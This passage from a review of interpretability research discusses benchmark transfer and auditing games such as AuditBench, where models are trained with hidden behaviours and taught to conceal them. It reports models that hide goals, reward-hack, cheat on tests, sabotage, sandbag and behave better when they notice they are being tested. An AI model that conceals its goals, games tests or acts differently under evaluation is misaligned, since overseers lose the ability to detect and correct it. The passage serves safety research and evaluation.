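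Geng and colleagues were testing faithfulness, not ranking discovery methods, but their error rates suggest that InterpBench results may not carry over to ordinary models. On the InterpBench networks, faithfulness was most reliable for choosing among circuits found by EAP-IG and least reliable for those found by subnetwork probing. On the ordinary models, the reverse was true.

Findings can also fail to carry over within a single ordinary model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a model's internal vectors. In chat-formatted text, they found a feature for refusing requests, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text.

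A disputed case from image recognition suggests that an unusual test network can seriously mislead researchers. For years, many researchers studied a classifier called InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. This helped persuade them that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and the theory of superposition explained why. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that InceptionV1's design caused the problem. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

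Cammarata helped find the original evidence, so this is partly a retraction, though the essay offers it as a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, one badly designed network influenced the field's choice of methods, since researchers adopted SAEs largely to undo superposition. SynthSAEBench deliberately includes superposition, so researchers would also need to check how well it represents real networks.

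### How to test transfer

Testing whether results carry over is hard mainly because ordinary models have no known correct circuit to score methods against. Circuits found by hand are a poor substitute. In Docstring, one of Geng and colleagues' tasks, a model continues the documentation for a piece of code. The hand-found circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 34% of test prompts, and several discovery methods returned circuits that matched the full model more often.

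Comparing lists of edges would also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models that were copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits had different edges depending on how common the tokens were, but edges that appeared only for tokens of one frequency mostly worked for the others too. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Two methods could therefore return different edges and both be right about the mechanism.

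It would be better to score each method's predictions about new interventions on new kinds of prompt. An example from Lee and colleagues shows why the prompts have to be new. Suppose every doctor in some training text is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes a translation model choose a masculine word. On that text, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two possibilities.

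The researchers would then compare three rankings of the same methods, one from many networks with built-in circuits and one from each of two separate groups of ordinary models. If the rankings from the two ordinary groups had a correlation of 0.9 with each other but only 0.3 with the ranking from built-in circuits, the built-in circuits would be a poor guide to ordinary models. If the rankings from the two ordinary groups also had a correlation of only 0.3 with each other, the best method would depend on the model, and no single ranking could be much use. The test would need plenty of methods, because two unrelated rankings of only ten methods have a correlation above 0.56 about one time in 20.

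The test could also check whether better construction narrows the gap. Researchers would repeat the comparison with compiled networks, then with strictly trained ones like those in InterpBench, and then with ordinary language models containing a planted mechanism. If agreement with ordinary models rose at each step, there would be good reason to keep building test networks. A similar test succeeded in image classification, where ImageNet's ranking of model designs held up on ImageNot, but gene-network methods did badly when researchers moved from DREAM5's simulated network to real organisms.

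### Networks with a hidden behaviour

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a language model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and other people try to find out what it is. The first team needs to know only what it trained the model to do, not how the model does it, so it can use a large model of the kind people use.

For its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model to conceal a goal connected with reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found the goal.

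People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start over as often as needed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

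Interpretability tools and a training-data search tool were key to the agent's success. In one run, the agent found internal evidence suggesting that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic warns that the success rates may be too high because its researchers used this game to develop the agent.

Results from one model are weak evidence about auditing in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, which contains 56 versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. They trained 14 behaviours into the model, including flattering the user, opposing AI regulation and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it.

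Many of the models then confessed when asked directly, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them to conceal in two ways. In *imitation training*, the model learned to copy answers from which another model had removed the confession. *Contrast training*, which produced fewer confessions, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

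The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it tools that needed no access to the model's internals. One made the model continue plain text instead of answering a question. Another made it write the user's next message, and a third let the agent write the first words of the model's answer. These tools made almost no difference until another language model supplied a wide variety of prompts for them, which raised the success rates to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

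### What did interpretability tools add?

All five interpretability tools fell far short of those figures. The two best were activation oracles and one form of steering. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal vectors in words. In steering, researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal values to change its output. SAEs helped little on any group of models. Another form of steering, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

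The table shows how much the interpretability tools changed the agent's success rate on average, in percentage points, compared with chatting alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment by imitation training | Concealment by contrast training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations demonstrating it | About 0 | −3.8 |

The four figures average about zero. Excluding honesty steering, the four remaining tools gain an average of roughly three points. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the agent had only 224 runs with chat alone on each group of models.

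SAEs did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent identified the opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs on models trained on documents and then taught by imitation to conceal it. With SAE features, which pointed to regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight runs. But activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the tools that needed no internal access raised it to 15.

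In another case, the model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. SAE features provided relevant evidence by pointing to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. AuditBench results therefore depend on how well the agent uses a tool as well as how much the tool reveals, so the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

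The success of methods that need no internal access may not generalize either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game from 2025, in which such methods were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

### The way in which a behaviour was planted

AuditBench plants the same behaviours in models in different ways, which allows the kind of transfer test that circuit benchmarks lack. The results did not carry over well. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with models that had learned the behaviours from documents and learned to conceal them through imitation, but on 22.2% with models that had learned the behaviours from conversations and learned to conceal them through contrast. For theRelatter group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

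Part of the explanation is that some tools recover traces of the training. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce similar text when asked to continue a passage. The text-continuation tool, which uses varied prompts, succeeded more than 80% of the time on these models, regardless of how they had been trained to conceal their behaviour. Some models were trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent made one of them write the user's messages, it generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic, like those in its training data. None of the interpretability tools helped to find this behaviour.

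An ordinary model might develop an unwanted behavior without training material that described or demonstrated it so clearly. Training on such explicit material also changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, which could make interpretability tools look more useful than they would be on a behavior that developed gradually.

Overfitting may be another part of the explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had learned concealment through imitation. The tools did worse on models that had learned it through contrast.

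These results also help explain why interpretability tools did so well in Anthropic's 2025 game. Its makers had used synthetic documents to plant the hidden goal, and AuditBench found that interpretability tools were most helpful on models trained in a similar way. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those of future models.

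AuditBench also has no penalty for false alarms. The agent knows that every model has a hidden behavior, and it can guess wrong nine times and still succeed on the tenth. An auditor of an ordinary model has to consider that there may be nothing to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included this possibility in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, where they gave a human auditor, working with an AI agent, three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. This is encouraging, but there were only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

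### An answer about behaviour

An auditor can win any of these games without explaining a mechanism. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, saying that it gives them only positive feedback is enough. The auditor doesn't have to find which components detect the researchers, or how those components change what the model writes. AuditBench's four versions of this model have the same correct answer, even if different training gave them different mechanisms.

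The models' makers don't know the mechanisms either. They trained each behaviour as a small addition to the original weights, which they left unchanged, so they know exactly which weights they added. But they could not read an algorithm from those weights any more than from the rest of the model. Auditing games can therefore show that an interpretability method is useful, but not that its account of the mechanism is correct.

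Benchmarks with known causal ground truth can still help researchers choose tools for ordinary models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained together. One turns an internal vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. On a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, agents with this tool did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

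Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. That support was necessary because the tool's training rewards descriptions from which the other model can rebuild the vector, and does not directly reward true ones. The tool had passed a test with a known answer, and it also gave useful results on a model for which no such answer was available. However, this is evidence from only one tool, and it does not compare how methods rank on benchmarks with how they rank on ordinary networks.

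### Should practical tasks be the standard?

Some researchers think usefulness is the right standard anyway. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why its mechanistic interpretability team had, by December 2025, stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finding a task on a current model that measures progress on that problem, and trying the simplest methods first. It calls such tasks "proxy tasks", and one example is discovering the hidden goal in an auditing game. These tasks are quite different from proxy scores such as faithfulness.

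Their main illustration comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but this was because it had become better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's internal vectors on a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with noticing a test. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers only partly understood the model, and SAEs did no better than this much simpler technique.

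Google DeepMind also cites its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024, as a cautionary example. The team measured progress mainly by how accurately SAEs rebuilt internal vectors with only a few active features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from testing practical predictions. For example, it expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. SAEs remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

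Potts (2025) had made a related complaint a few months earlier in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to analyse the model's circuits. Potts could not name a clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer, but still favoured a large long-term investment in it, arguing that behavioural tests will eventually fail. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 are a fairly good example of behavioural tests failing and of interpretability helping as Potts had hoped.

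Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. Another is that Claude and other systems have done unwanted things to real people and computer systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they acted.

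Practical tasks avoid much of the transfer problem because researchers can carry them out on the models they care about, but they have other weaknesses. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching only models that openly admit they are going to lie. Researchers also have to rule out side effects of interventions separately, since subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it.

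A more basic problem is that success doesn't show that anybody understands the mechanism. Steering can work for reasons nobody knows, just as Matryoshka Attribution could find weights that control refusal without explaining how refusal works. Google DeepMind accepts partial understanding if it is useful, and suggests judging attempts at full understanding by their practical results too, such as whether they correctly predict the effect of an intervention. By this standard, a benchmark of built-in circuits is worth pursuing only if success on it is evidence of success elsewhere, which the missing transfer test would check.

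### The case for full mechanisms

Other researchers still want complete explanations, an ambition that Barez and colleagues list among six current approaches to interpretability. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares practical methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, so a programmer can hold a wrong idea for a long time. With a debugger, which shows what the program is doing, the programmer often finds several wrong assumptions at once. The essay argues that this fuller view would be especially valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may be deceiving its makers.

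Its other main argument is that people can better judge whether a safety measure will keep working on a very different future model, and have much more warning that it may fail, if they know why it works and not only that it worked before.

The essay also disputes the idea that progress towards complete explanation can't be measured. For example, researchers can test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with its average over the model's general training text, which is a harder test than using averages from the task alone. The author's team has trained new models with sparse connections, in which the circuits for some simple behaviours need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. By comparison, the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels.

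This is real progress in making circuits smaller, but the same trade-off applies, because the team made the new models easier to interpret and the author only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing ones. The tests also still measure faithfulness, which can favour the worse of two circuits. The author admits that none of the current measures is fully reliable, but thinks researchers can replace them with stricter ones as they find the faults.

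In a comment on the essay, a critic argued that full understanding is probably impossible. Being certain of even one answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. This is hard in practice because backup components can hide the effect of an intervention. If researchers settle for a well-supported answer instead, the critic sees little reason to distinguish their work from practical interpretability work.

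A supporter replied that practical methods may achieve less in the end. If developers use an internal warning signal to decide how to train a model, the model may stop producing the signal but still have the fault. Someone who understood the cause could correct the fault directly. Neither side wants the other to stop, and they disagree mostly about how likely the ambitious work is to succeed in time.

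Cammarata is more optimistic about its chances. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron activity patterns examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on how broadly people define a job and how much weak activity they count. A sensible description of a neuron can also be wrong, as the false interpretations of BERT and the microprocessor showed. Networks with built-in mechanisms could help check this. Researchers could interpret the neurons of a trained network without seeing its program, write down the algorithm their interpretations imply, and compare it with the built-in one.
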